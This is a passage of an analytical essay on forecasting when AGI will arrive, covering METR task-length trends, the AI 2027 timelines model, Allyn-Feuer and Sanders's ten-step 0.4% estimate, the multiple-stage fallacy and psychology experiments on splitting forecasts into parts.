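Evolution produced human brains with far less than this, so something in the estimate must be wrong. The most likely error is the assumption that each increase in computing power brings an equal share of the progress. Progress may come mostly near the end, as it seems to have done in evolution. Chimpanzees fall far short of human ability by most people's standards, even though their ancestors had already been evolving for more than 99% of the time it took to produce humans.

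The growth rate of computing power has also changed. For several years after 2012, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase took three years instead of the 20 it had taken before.

A defender of long timelines can reply that computing power was never the bottleneck, because nobody would know how to build AGI even with an unlimited amount of it. This is close to Bouchard's view. But Hanson himself has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which researchers cannot explore until the hardware improves. If he is right, better hardware also leads to more of the ideas that look like independent breakthroughs.

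AI systems may now be adding to research effort. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they had sped up work at one leading developer. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The public cannot check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that influenced METR's conclusions the most. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

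### Whether the growth will last

A forecaster who extrapolates recent acceleration can be as wrong as one who extrapolates a slow average pace. Training budgets cannot grow tenfold every year for decades, and progress may slow when that growth stops.

*METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of software task models could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024, and then began growing about tenfold a year. The post attributes part of this acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Developers had been spending little on it, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of the total, so the post expected task length to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027.

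Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued that the data already fit a slowdown. METR fits an exponential curve to the task lengths, but Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, straightens and then levels off. They used 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and estimated that the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025.

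They also tried a model that treats AI's ability as the product of two parts, the base language model and the reasoning that developers later trained into it. Each part follows its own sigmoid. They estimated that the base model passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The overall curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

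They prove that if the inflection points in such a product are evenly spaced, the total grows exponentially until the first part slows, continues to grow at a declining rate while the others take over, and levels off after the last. A series of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like one smooth exponential, but that growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming.

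The statistical case for the sigmoid is weak. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but these errors were calculated from raw task lengths, so they depend mostly on the last few models. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of task length, which gives early and late models similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they scored each curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative that forecasters should take seriously.

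On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised that to allow for a possible speed-up. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model that managed about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She also warned that METR's estimate was very noisy. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no progress over the earlier model.

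In November 2026, METR published a larger set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth was still exponential on some kinds of work, mainly tasks that a computer can check. The two-part model should have begun to flatten more than four months earlier.

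Models did worse at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, test designs improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar split in April. Progress on three of its four measures had sped up since the arrival of reasoning models, which were improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focused mainly on programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later results, which is a better test than how well it fit earlier ones. But Epoch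 AI was looking for acceleration, and none of the eight types of curve it tried was a sigmoid.

The gap is wider still in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

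Better estimates of the task lengths would not remove this disagreement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measured pace is fairly reliable for the tasks METR chose, but a forecaster who applies it to management or scientific judgment has to assume that progress there will follow the same pace.

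### The same method with a near date

Estimating progress piece by piece can also produce short timelines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this method for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder." This AI could do any coding task the company's best engineer can, work 30 times as fast, and be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

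Their preferred model, "benchmarks and gaps," starts with RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. They estimated when AI would match the best human score, and then how many months it would take to close each gap between the test and the real job. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median for each gap, in months, assuming that AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace.

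| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialized skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

With the same list and target, the model gave a median of 2028 using Lifland's estimates, 2027 using Jurkovic's and 2032 using FutureSearch's. They disagreed most about working without automatic feedback, which METR still found models weak at in late 2026. Jurkovic described his figure for it as "mostly an intuitive guess."

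Hanson had held the pace constant, but Lifland and Jurkovic assumed it would rise as AI took over more of the research. When a critic reran the original code without this speed-up, Lifland's median moved about four years later, while his largest single gap was 18 months. The code also contained an error that, in one example, made AI progress halfway to the superhuman coder 3.06 times as fast as without AI's help, when it should have been 1.87 times as fast. The forecasters said this error shifted the median by about nine months.

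Critics also objected to the curves. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40 to 45% weight to the possibility that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before. On such a curve, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI can complete tasks of any length after 45 months, whether the initial task length was 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The curve might still be a fair approximation over a short period, but there were too few data to distinguish it from many other curves.

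The RE-Bench data had less influence than the model's name implies. A curve fitted to past scores predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026, but the forecasters then set their own ranges for the date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also relied on a guess that the maximum possible score was about 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the best human level. If they had assumed a maximum of 1.4, the curve would have predicted that AI would never reach that level.

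Any list of gaps is also open to the objection that people have often discovered new gaps after closing the ones they knew about. Lifland allowed a median of 5.5 months for everything he had left out. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic said the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

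Lifland revised the model in May 2025, moving his median from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095. That December, the AI Futures Project replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. The group then shortened its forecasts again in November 2026.

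Events have supported some parts of the *AI 2027* scenario better than others. Mowshowitz notes that research speed at Anthropic doubled, according to METR, several months earlier than in the scenario. But Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

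## Combining the estimates, and the multiple-stage critique

A forecaster who has a probability for each item on a list still needs one for the whole list. The rule for calculating it is exact. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here P(B given A) means the probability of B if A has happened. Longer lists continue in the same way. This is the chain rule, and it holds for any events, related or not. Forecasters who use it can still go wrong by putting in bad numbers or listing events that don't all have to happen.

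### What a shared cause does to the total

Suppose ten capabilities each have an 80% chance of being ready by a certain year. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are ready by then is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Now suppose that all ten depend on one general learning method, which is equally likely to keep improving or to stall. If it keeps improving, each capability has a 98% chance of being ready. If it stalls, each has a 62% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each capability still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all ten are ready is 82% if the method keeps improving and under 1% if it stalls, which averages to 41%.

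The chain rule gives the same 41% if the forecaster updates each probability on the earlier successes. The first capability is 80% likely. If it is ready, the method has probably kept improving, so the second is 84% likely. If the first nine are ready, the tenth is 97% likely. A forecaster who uses 80% at every step ignores the evidence that nine successes would provide about the tenth.

The separate estimates therefore only loosely constrain the joint probability. If ten problems each have an 80% chance of being solved, the chance that all ten are solved can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the problems are always solved or left unsolved together, and zero if at least one always remains unsolved. Dependence can lower the joint probability when problems require the same researchers and computers, so that progress on one slows progress on another. In AI, dependence probably raises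 it more often, because computing power and general training methods have improved many abilities at once.

### Combining dates

The same problem arises with dates. Suppose each of ten capabilities has a median arrival time of 20 years and a constant chance of arriving each year until it does (an exponential waiting time). The table shows when the last one arrives.

| How the ten capabilities are related | Median time until all are ready | Chance that all are ready within 20 years |
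|---|---|---|
| They all arrive together | 20 years | 50% |
| Researchers work on all of them at once, and they are independent | 78 years | 0.1% |
| Researchers work on them one after another | About 280 years | Less than 1 in 100 million |

Someone who hears only that "each of these is probably 20 years away" could defend any of the three medians.

The estimate is as high as 78 years, even though the projects run in parallel, because the slowest capability sets the date. Each capability has a 3% chance of taking more than a century, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 27%. If the forecaster were instead sure that each capability would take between 15 and 25 years, all ten would be finished within 25 years, however their durations were related. Dependence matters most when the individual estimates are very uncertain, as they usually are for unsolved problems in basic research.

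The 280-year figure requires that nobody can start on a problem until someone has solved the one before it. This is a poor description of AI research, where people have been working on planning, generalization and data efficiency at the same time for decades. The weaker claim that some problems become much easier once others are solved is more plausible.

AI Impacts used the median subfield to turn its survey of researchers into a date, which avoided having to estimate how correlated progress is across subfields. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs every subfield should use the slowest one, which requires estimating that correlation.

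### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known forecast that explicitly multiplies the probabilities of its steps is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which put the chance at 0.4%. It was an entry in a 2023 contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won a prize in a large technology forecasting tournament.

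They used the contest's demanding definition of AGI, which requires an AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks for about what people cost or less. They called this "transformative AGI" and set the cost limit at $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. This definition excludes superhuman systems that cost more and cheap ones with large gaps in their abilities.

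Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Probability | A main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Twenty years is short, and AI researchers have often been overconfident |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | Many skills require slow feedback from the real world |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Matching a human brain may take a vast amount of computation |
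| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | Existing robot bodies are not good enough for most jobs |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | Factories and power plants would have to go up much faster than today |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments are more likely to step in as transformative AGI gets close |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An expensive superhuman AI might advise people to slow down |
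| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would cut the supply of advanced chips |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% | There is about a 10% chance of one in 20 years |

In their derailment steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 70% chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043. They thought a severe war by 2042 was 40% likely on the path to transformative AGI, but they did not claim that every such war would stop AGI.

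The low total depends heavily on the deadline and the definition. The same framework gives 41% by 2100. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053 and said AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI. One reader argued that the contest's organizers mainly cared about threats to humanity, which an expensive AI without a body could pose. He got 4% after dropping the steps on cost and robots, and 9% after also dropping those on chips and power.

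Only some of the ten steps resemble the items on Bouchard's or Hendrycks's lists. Grouping them shows how much each kind of obstacle contributes.

| Group | Steps | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Missing abilities | Algorithms, fast learning, robots | 14% |
| Cost | Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Production | Chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment | Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics, depressions | 38% |

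The estimates for the missing abilities alone give a chance of about 14% within 20 years. This figure is approximate because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the AI was already cheap to run when they estimated the chance for robots. Still, a forecaster could accept everything they wrote about unsolved research problems and put the chance far above 1%. Including cost lowers the 14% to 2.3%, adding production lowers it to 1.1%, and adding the risk of derailment lowers it to 0.4%.

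Disputing one step also doesn't change the total much. Treating the cost target as certain, for example, raises it only to 2.5%, even though cost has the lowest probability of the ten steps. A cause shared by several steps could change it much more. If AI sped up research on algorithms, chips and robots, and this raised the probability of each of the first five steps to 80%, the total would be 12%, about 30 times the published figure.

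### Were the ten steps a trick?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities, as they did, was "almost fated to produce low odds," and asked whether they had missed parallel routes to the same goal or failed to make their probabilities properly conditional.

They said they had allowed for parallel routes by keeping the steps general, so that any algorithm and any kind of robot would count. Their one firm technical assumption, which they defended at length, was that AI in 2043 would run on transistors made in expensive factories. They also said that conditioning on the earlier steps had greatly changed several of their estimates. For instance, they would have put the probability of a massive expansion of chip production well below 46% if they had not assumed a world on track for transformative AGI. The same assumption led them to raise their estimates of the risks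 of war and regulation and lower their estimate of the risk of natural pandemics.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that for many of the steps, a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another, so they don't all have to succeed. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can get by with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. The sum has a 50% chance of being above average, while the chance that all five are is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

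Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities and that the cost estimate already covered a wide range of computing needs. Christiano agreed that he had been unfair about the range, but he pointed out that conditioning doesn't solve the main problem. In his example the five quantities are independent, so each conditional probability is 50%, and the chain rule correctly gives a 3% chance that all five are above average, but they didn't all need to be above average.

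For the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the brain's computation as their reference point and put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which is a high estimate. Sanders said that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's 16% probability. That change alone would raise the total to between 0.6% and 0.9%. But if so much less computation were needed, the world would also need fewer new chips and power plants, so the probability of the production step should rise too.

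Another reader noticed that five of the ten steps covered events that could slow AI down, while none covered unexpected events that could speed it up. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. Giving each a 5% chance of putting AGI back on track for 2043 raises the total probability from 0.4% to 14%. At 1% each, the total is about 3%. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such events and agreed that doing so produced much higher numbers.

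This concession is serious, even though the reader's 5% figures were only illustrative and he acknowledged that speeding things up by decades may be harder than delaying them by a few years. A forecast of 0.4% is defensible only if the total probability of everything the forecasters left out is also well below 1%. Few people can justify that much confidence about an event 20 years away.

The same reader doubted that the war estimate was fully conditional. By that point in the chain, the world has massively expanded its chip production, and much of the new capacity would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. Sanders accepted this and said they might have relied too much on where factories were in 2023.

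The order of events also caused confusion. The first five steps together have a probability of about 1%, so if they all happen by 2043, they will probably finish only shortly before the deadline. It was unclear how the remaining months could contain a 62% chance of derailment. Sanders explained that the derailments come before transformative AGI, in a world that would otherwise have reached it on time. That makes the structure coherent. It also means that a delay of a few years is often enough to miss the deadline, which is why the derailment figures are so high. Forecasters who thought the technical steps were easy would expect years of slack, so they should also give lower chances of derailment.

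Christiano raised a different kind of dependence when he asked about self-driving cars. Sanders had cited their slow progress as a reason to doubt that AGIs would learn faster than people. But if researchers still lack the right algorithms, or if computers are still far too weak to match a brain, that would already explain why the cars learn slowly. Using their slow progress as evidence for a third obstacle double-counts it. Lists of unsolved subproblems are especially vulnerable to this error. A robot that fails to tidy a kitchen could count against AI under planning, generalization, data efficiency and reliability, even if it failed for only one reason.

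Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how much AI would accelerate its own development. He accepted that if the acceleration was large, the ten estimates would look too low and too independent, but he expected it to be modest for a long time. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, he argued, its roughly 400 employees could do the work of 800. That would help without transforming the field, and experiments would still need chips and time. Christiano considered automated research one of the most important factors in any AGI forecast.

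The pace at Anthropic recently doubled, which METR thought was probably due mostly to AI. Sanders expected that an effect of this size would not be decisive. But it shows that one cause can already affect several steps on his list at once, since faster AI research improves algorithms, learning speed and running costs.

### Silver's six stages

The standard example used to criticize forecasts like this one comes from American politics. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom," divided the race into six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances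 gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. If he had a 50% chance of surviving each of the remaining two, his chance of winning should have been 25%. Prediction markets put it at about 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, used the gap to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which is getting a misleadingly low probability by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

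He thought Silver's low starting probability may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people. He saw the mistake as assuming that a candidate who had won four stages would have only even odds in the fifth and sixth. The market's figure corresponds to something like 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in 2015 there was a 1 in 8 chance that Trump's support was solid and a 7 in 8 chance that it was soft. He would have a 95% chance of surviving each stage if it was solid and a 40% chance if it was soft.

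| Stage | Chance of surviving it, given that he survived all earlier stages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 6 | 90% |

The first figure is close to Silver's 50%, but the later ones are higher because each victory makes it more likely that the support is solid. The product is about 10%, six times Silver's figure, and the chance of winning after four stages is 77%, close to the market's estimate. A forecaster could have agreed with Silver about the first stage and considered Trump a clear underdog, yet still avoided Silver's error.

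Silver later reached a similar number in a different way. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% had been too low, but 10% or 15% "would have been entirely appropriate." He mainly blamed not having a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the model and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. If Wang is right, correct multiplication would have fixed only part of the forecast, because Silver was also discounting good evidence.

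Silver didn't stick to his six stages, either. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces his later estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December, and 12 to 13% in early January. He had raised his estimate sixfold in five months, before any state had voted, which suggests that he gave more weight to the accumulating evidence than the original coin tosses would have allowed.

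Trump's victory alone is weak evidence against the 2% estimate, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The comparison after four stages is more informative because it tests the conditional probabilities directly, but it is only one comparison in one race, and it relies on the market's price being correct.

### The three alleged errors

Yudkowsky blamed the fallacy on three errors. One is multiplying probabilities without properly conditioning them on the earlier stages. He thought that even people who know to do this update too little when they only imagine a surprise. Someone who actually saw Trump win four stages would rethink their whole view of the Republican Party, but if merely asked to suppose it, they would probably adjust that view only a little.

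This matters for AI because early successes would greatly surprise a skeptic. To estimate the chance of solving continual learning, given that researchers have already solved hierarchical planning and generalization, the skeptic has to imagine a world in which they were badly wrong about deep learning. In that world, most of their reasons for pessimism about continual learning may no longer hold.

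A forecaster's general outlook may also affect every stage. Carlsmith's report on the risk of an AI takeover multiplies six conditional probabilities, and reviewers gave their own figures for each. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave a higher figure for one stage tended to give higher figures for others. This is only suggestive, because there were few reviewers and the correlations are not independent. But multiplying the stages canturn a difference in outlook into a much larger difference in the final estimate. Giving each of the six stages 80% instead of 50% raises the result from 1.6% to 26%.

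Another error is to overlook alternative routes that skip some of the listed stages. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth never became a real obstacle. Christiano's complaint about algorithms, chips and robots concerns the same error, because strength in one area can make a stage in another unnecessary.

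The third error is a preference for moderate probabilities. People who have read about overconfidence are reluctant to say 98%, even when 98% is correct. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and someone breaks it into 20 steps. The steps must average about 99.5% for their product to be 90%. If each step gets a cautious-sounding 95%, the product is only 36%. Yudkowsky also said that skeptics will be tempted to keep adding stages.

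The highest probability in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table was 95%, for avoiding a depression. They invited critics to enter their own numbers and said it would be difficult to get above 10%. That difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems, because many events that do happen would also be hard to put above 10% if someone divided them into ten uncertain-looking parts.

### Is it really a fallacy?

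The usual reply is that the chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct chance that all the stages happen, however many there are. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the inputs was wrong or one of the stages was unnecessary. A critic should be able to identify which, and pointing out that a forecast has ten stages does not do that.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, made this case after Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could freeze him after death and people in the future could revive him. He pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote to the original. For instance, he gave a low chance that reviving him as a computer simulation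 would be too expensive, because a civilization that got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

He had also considered other routes, such as repairing the frozen body directly, which he gave less than a 0.1% chance. He was not a motivated skeptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that they implied a combined 75% chance of failing for some unlisted reason, and he lowered that figure in a later version. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises and take them fully into account.

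One reader thought Kaufman had still not accounted for the links between his estimates. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. Checking roughly 30 estimates for such links is daunting, so Kaufman may have followed the rule exactly and still arrived at too low a probability.

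His main complaint was that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, Silver's forecast and his own cryonics estimate, and nobody yet knew whether cryonics would work. He pointed out that businesses use the method in a way people can check regularly. They estimate what share of website visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in their basket, and what share of those will pay. According to him, multiplying these shares predicts the final share fairly well, and much better than guessing it directly.

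The comparison is limited because a business can learn the conditional probabilities by measuring each step on thousands of customers. AI forecasters have no comparable data on, for example, how often solving continual learning leads to solving hierarchical planning. The method's success on websites shows that the arithmetic is sound, but it is little evidence that people can guess the inputs well.

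A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, also reported that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This is one person's recollection, and those forecasters mostly worked on shorter-term questions than the arrival of AGI, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether. Experiments on splitting a forecast into parts give more systematic evidence.

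Adding probabilities can mislead as well as multiplying them, because people can make an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. They rarely do the sum openly, and more often say that there are many possible paths to AGI, which leaves the impression that at least one must work. For the three events that might speed up AI, the total was 14% if each got 5% and 3% if each got 1%, and there was little evidence for either figure. Paths can also share a cause, so a single obstacle may block several of them.

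Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is open to more serious criticism for leaving out alternative routes and events that would raise the probability than for its number of stages. Because they took conditioning seriously and made many of their assumptions explicit, readers could find the weak points. The estimate would have been harder to correct if they had only stated 0.4%.

### Lists that multiply nothing

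Many arguments for long timelines don't involve multiplying probabilities. Hanson's estimate of a century or more, for example, doesn't require ten unlikely things to happen together, so the multiple-stage critique mostly doesn't apply to it.

Bouchard's list is more exposed to the multiple-stage critique. She didn't assign separate probabilities to her six problems, so she can't have chosen probabilities that were too moderate, but her readers have to judge by intuition how likely researchers are to solve all six soon. Six unsolved problems sound much more discouraging than one, even if they share a solution.

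One way to test the intuition is to imagine that by 2032 researchers have solved five of the six problems and have systems that plan, keep learning, generalize, need little data and rarely make mistakes. Learning from video might still look as hard as it did in 2025 if it poses some special difficulty, but the new methods would probably help, and so might the new systems themselves. Someone who would find the sixth problem much easier in that world has been treating the problems as too independent.

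The criticism about alternative routes applies to any list of requirements, with or without numerical estimates. If people can work around a missing ability, or other strengths can compensate for it, slow progress on that ability doesn't hold back AGI.

A defender of long timelines can avoid the rest of the critique by relying on a single item. The chance of meeting all the requirements is at most the chance of meeting the least likely one. So if AGI requires continual learning, and continual learning has a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, then AGI has at most a 5% chance of arriving by then. This limit holds however closely the items are linked, and it requires no multiplication.

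The forecaster must then justify a low probability for that one item. A problem's age alone usually isn't enough. Hierarchical planning has gone 35 years without a solution, yet Laplace's rule still gives it a 22% chance of being solved within ten years. If AGI requires hierarchical planning, that would support a forecast that AGI probably won't arrive within a decade, but 22% is far above Bouchard's figure of much less than 1 in 10,000. A probability that low requires either strong evidence that one particular problem is almost impossible to solve in the time available, or several problems whose solutions are largely independent of each other.

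## Experiments on splitting a forecast into parts

Bouchard expects that people would give longer AI timelines if they first forecast each missing ability separately. Psychologists have run many experiments on splitting forecasts this way, though mostly on topics such as tobacco production and Christmas shopping. Splitting often changes people's answers. It tends to make them more accurate when people know more about the parts than about the whole, or when it happens to raise answers that were too low or lower answers that were too high.

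### Quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions with known answers. About half the students estimated each answer directly. The rest estimated parts of each answer, which were combined using simple arithmetic. For example, to work out how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970, they estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those families that had Polaroids, the packs used per Polaroid owner, and the share of the film that was color.

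The table shows the factor by which the typical student's answer was off. If the right answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest median error among the groups that answered the question.

| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
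| High school dropouts in a year | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film | 5.1–21 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 9.0–103 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent in to a radio contest | 351–831 | 148–185 |

Splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most on the hardest questions. But students who split the postcard question were still typically wrong by a factor of more than 100, presumably because they had little idea how many teenagers had entered the contest or how many cards each had written.

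The researchers had also chosen the parts themselves, looking for ones that people knew something about, whereas AI forecasters usually have to choose their own. Eleven students who had to choose their own parts for two of the questions did somewhat worse than 11 who received ready-made ones, though the difference could have been due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested splitting in an experiment with 280 people and ten questions. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities that ran into the millions or billions. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The error for annual immigration from Argentina rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. People disagreed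 about each part of that question as much as about the total, so splitting it only added more sources of error.

Errors compound when a forecaster multiplies estimates together. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If a forecaster is typically off by a factor of two on each of six quantities, the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power of √6) when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 64 when they all go in the same direction. Splitting a forecast improves accuracy only if a direct estimate would have been further off. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise recommends splitting mostly for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

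By this standard, a list of unsolved research problems is a poor way to split a forecast. Predicting when researchers will solve hierarchical planning is hardly easier than predicting when AGI will arrive, and a forecaster who is too pessimistic about one problem in deep learning will probably be too pessimistic about the others. Some steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast are better suited to the method, because forecasters can consult long records of wars, depressions and chip factory construction.

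MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment also gives little reason to split a question whose answer is a moderate probability. They thought splitting helped because people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. They suggested that the same might apply to very small numbers, such as the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, but they did not test any. If the chance of AGI within ten years were really 1 in 10,000, splitting might help people see that, but they can already think directly about a 20% chance.

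### Probabilities

There is less evidence on probabilities, and it is more mixed. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked for probability distributions, which show how likely each possible value of a quantity is, rather than single best guesses. Splitting did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration. This is discouraging for AI timelines, where a forecaster needs to know how uncertain to be as well as which year to name.

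In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. Using the related event gave more accurate probabilities, and the students' answers were more consistent when they took the questionnaire again.

A forecaster who used a related event B to estimate the probability of A would calculate:

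P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

This formula also counts the cases where B doesn't happen, which are left out when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of a list of requirements. Suppose continual learning has a 20% chance of being ready by a certain year, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then if it is. Treating continual learning as a requirement gives a 10% chance of AGI. If the forecaster allows a 5% chance of AGI when continual learning isn't ready, that adds 0.8 × 5%, for a total of 14%. A forecaster using the formula has to estimate the chance of AGI without the supposed requirement, rather than setting it to zero without having to defend that choice.

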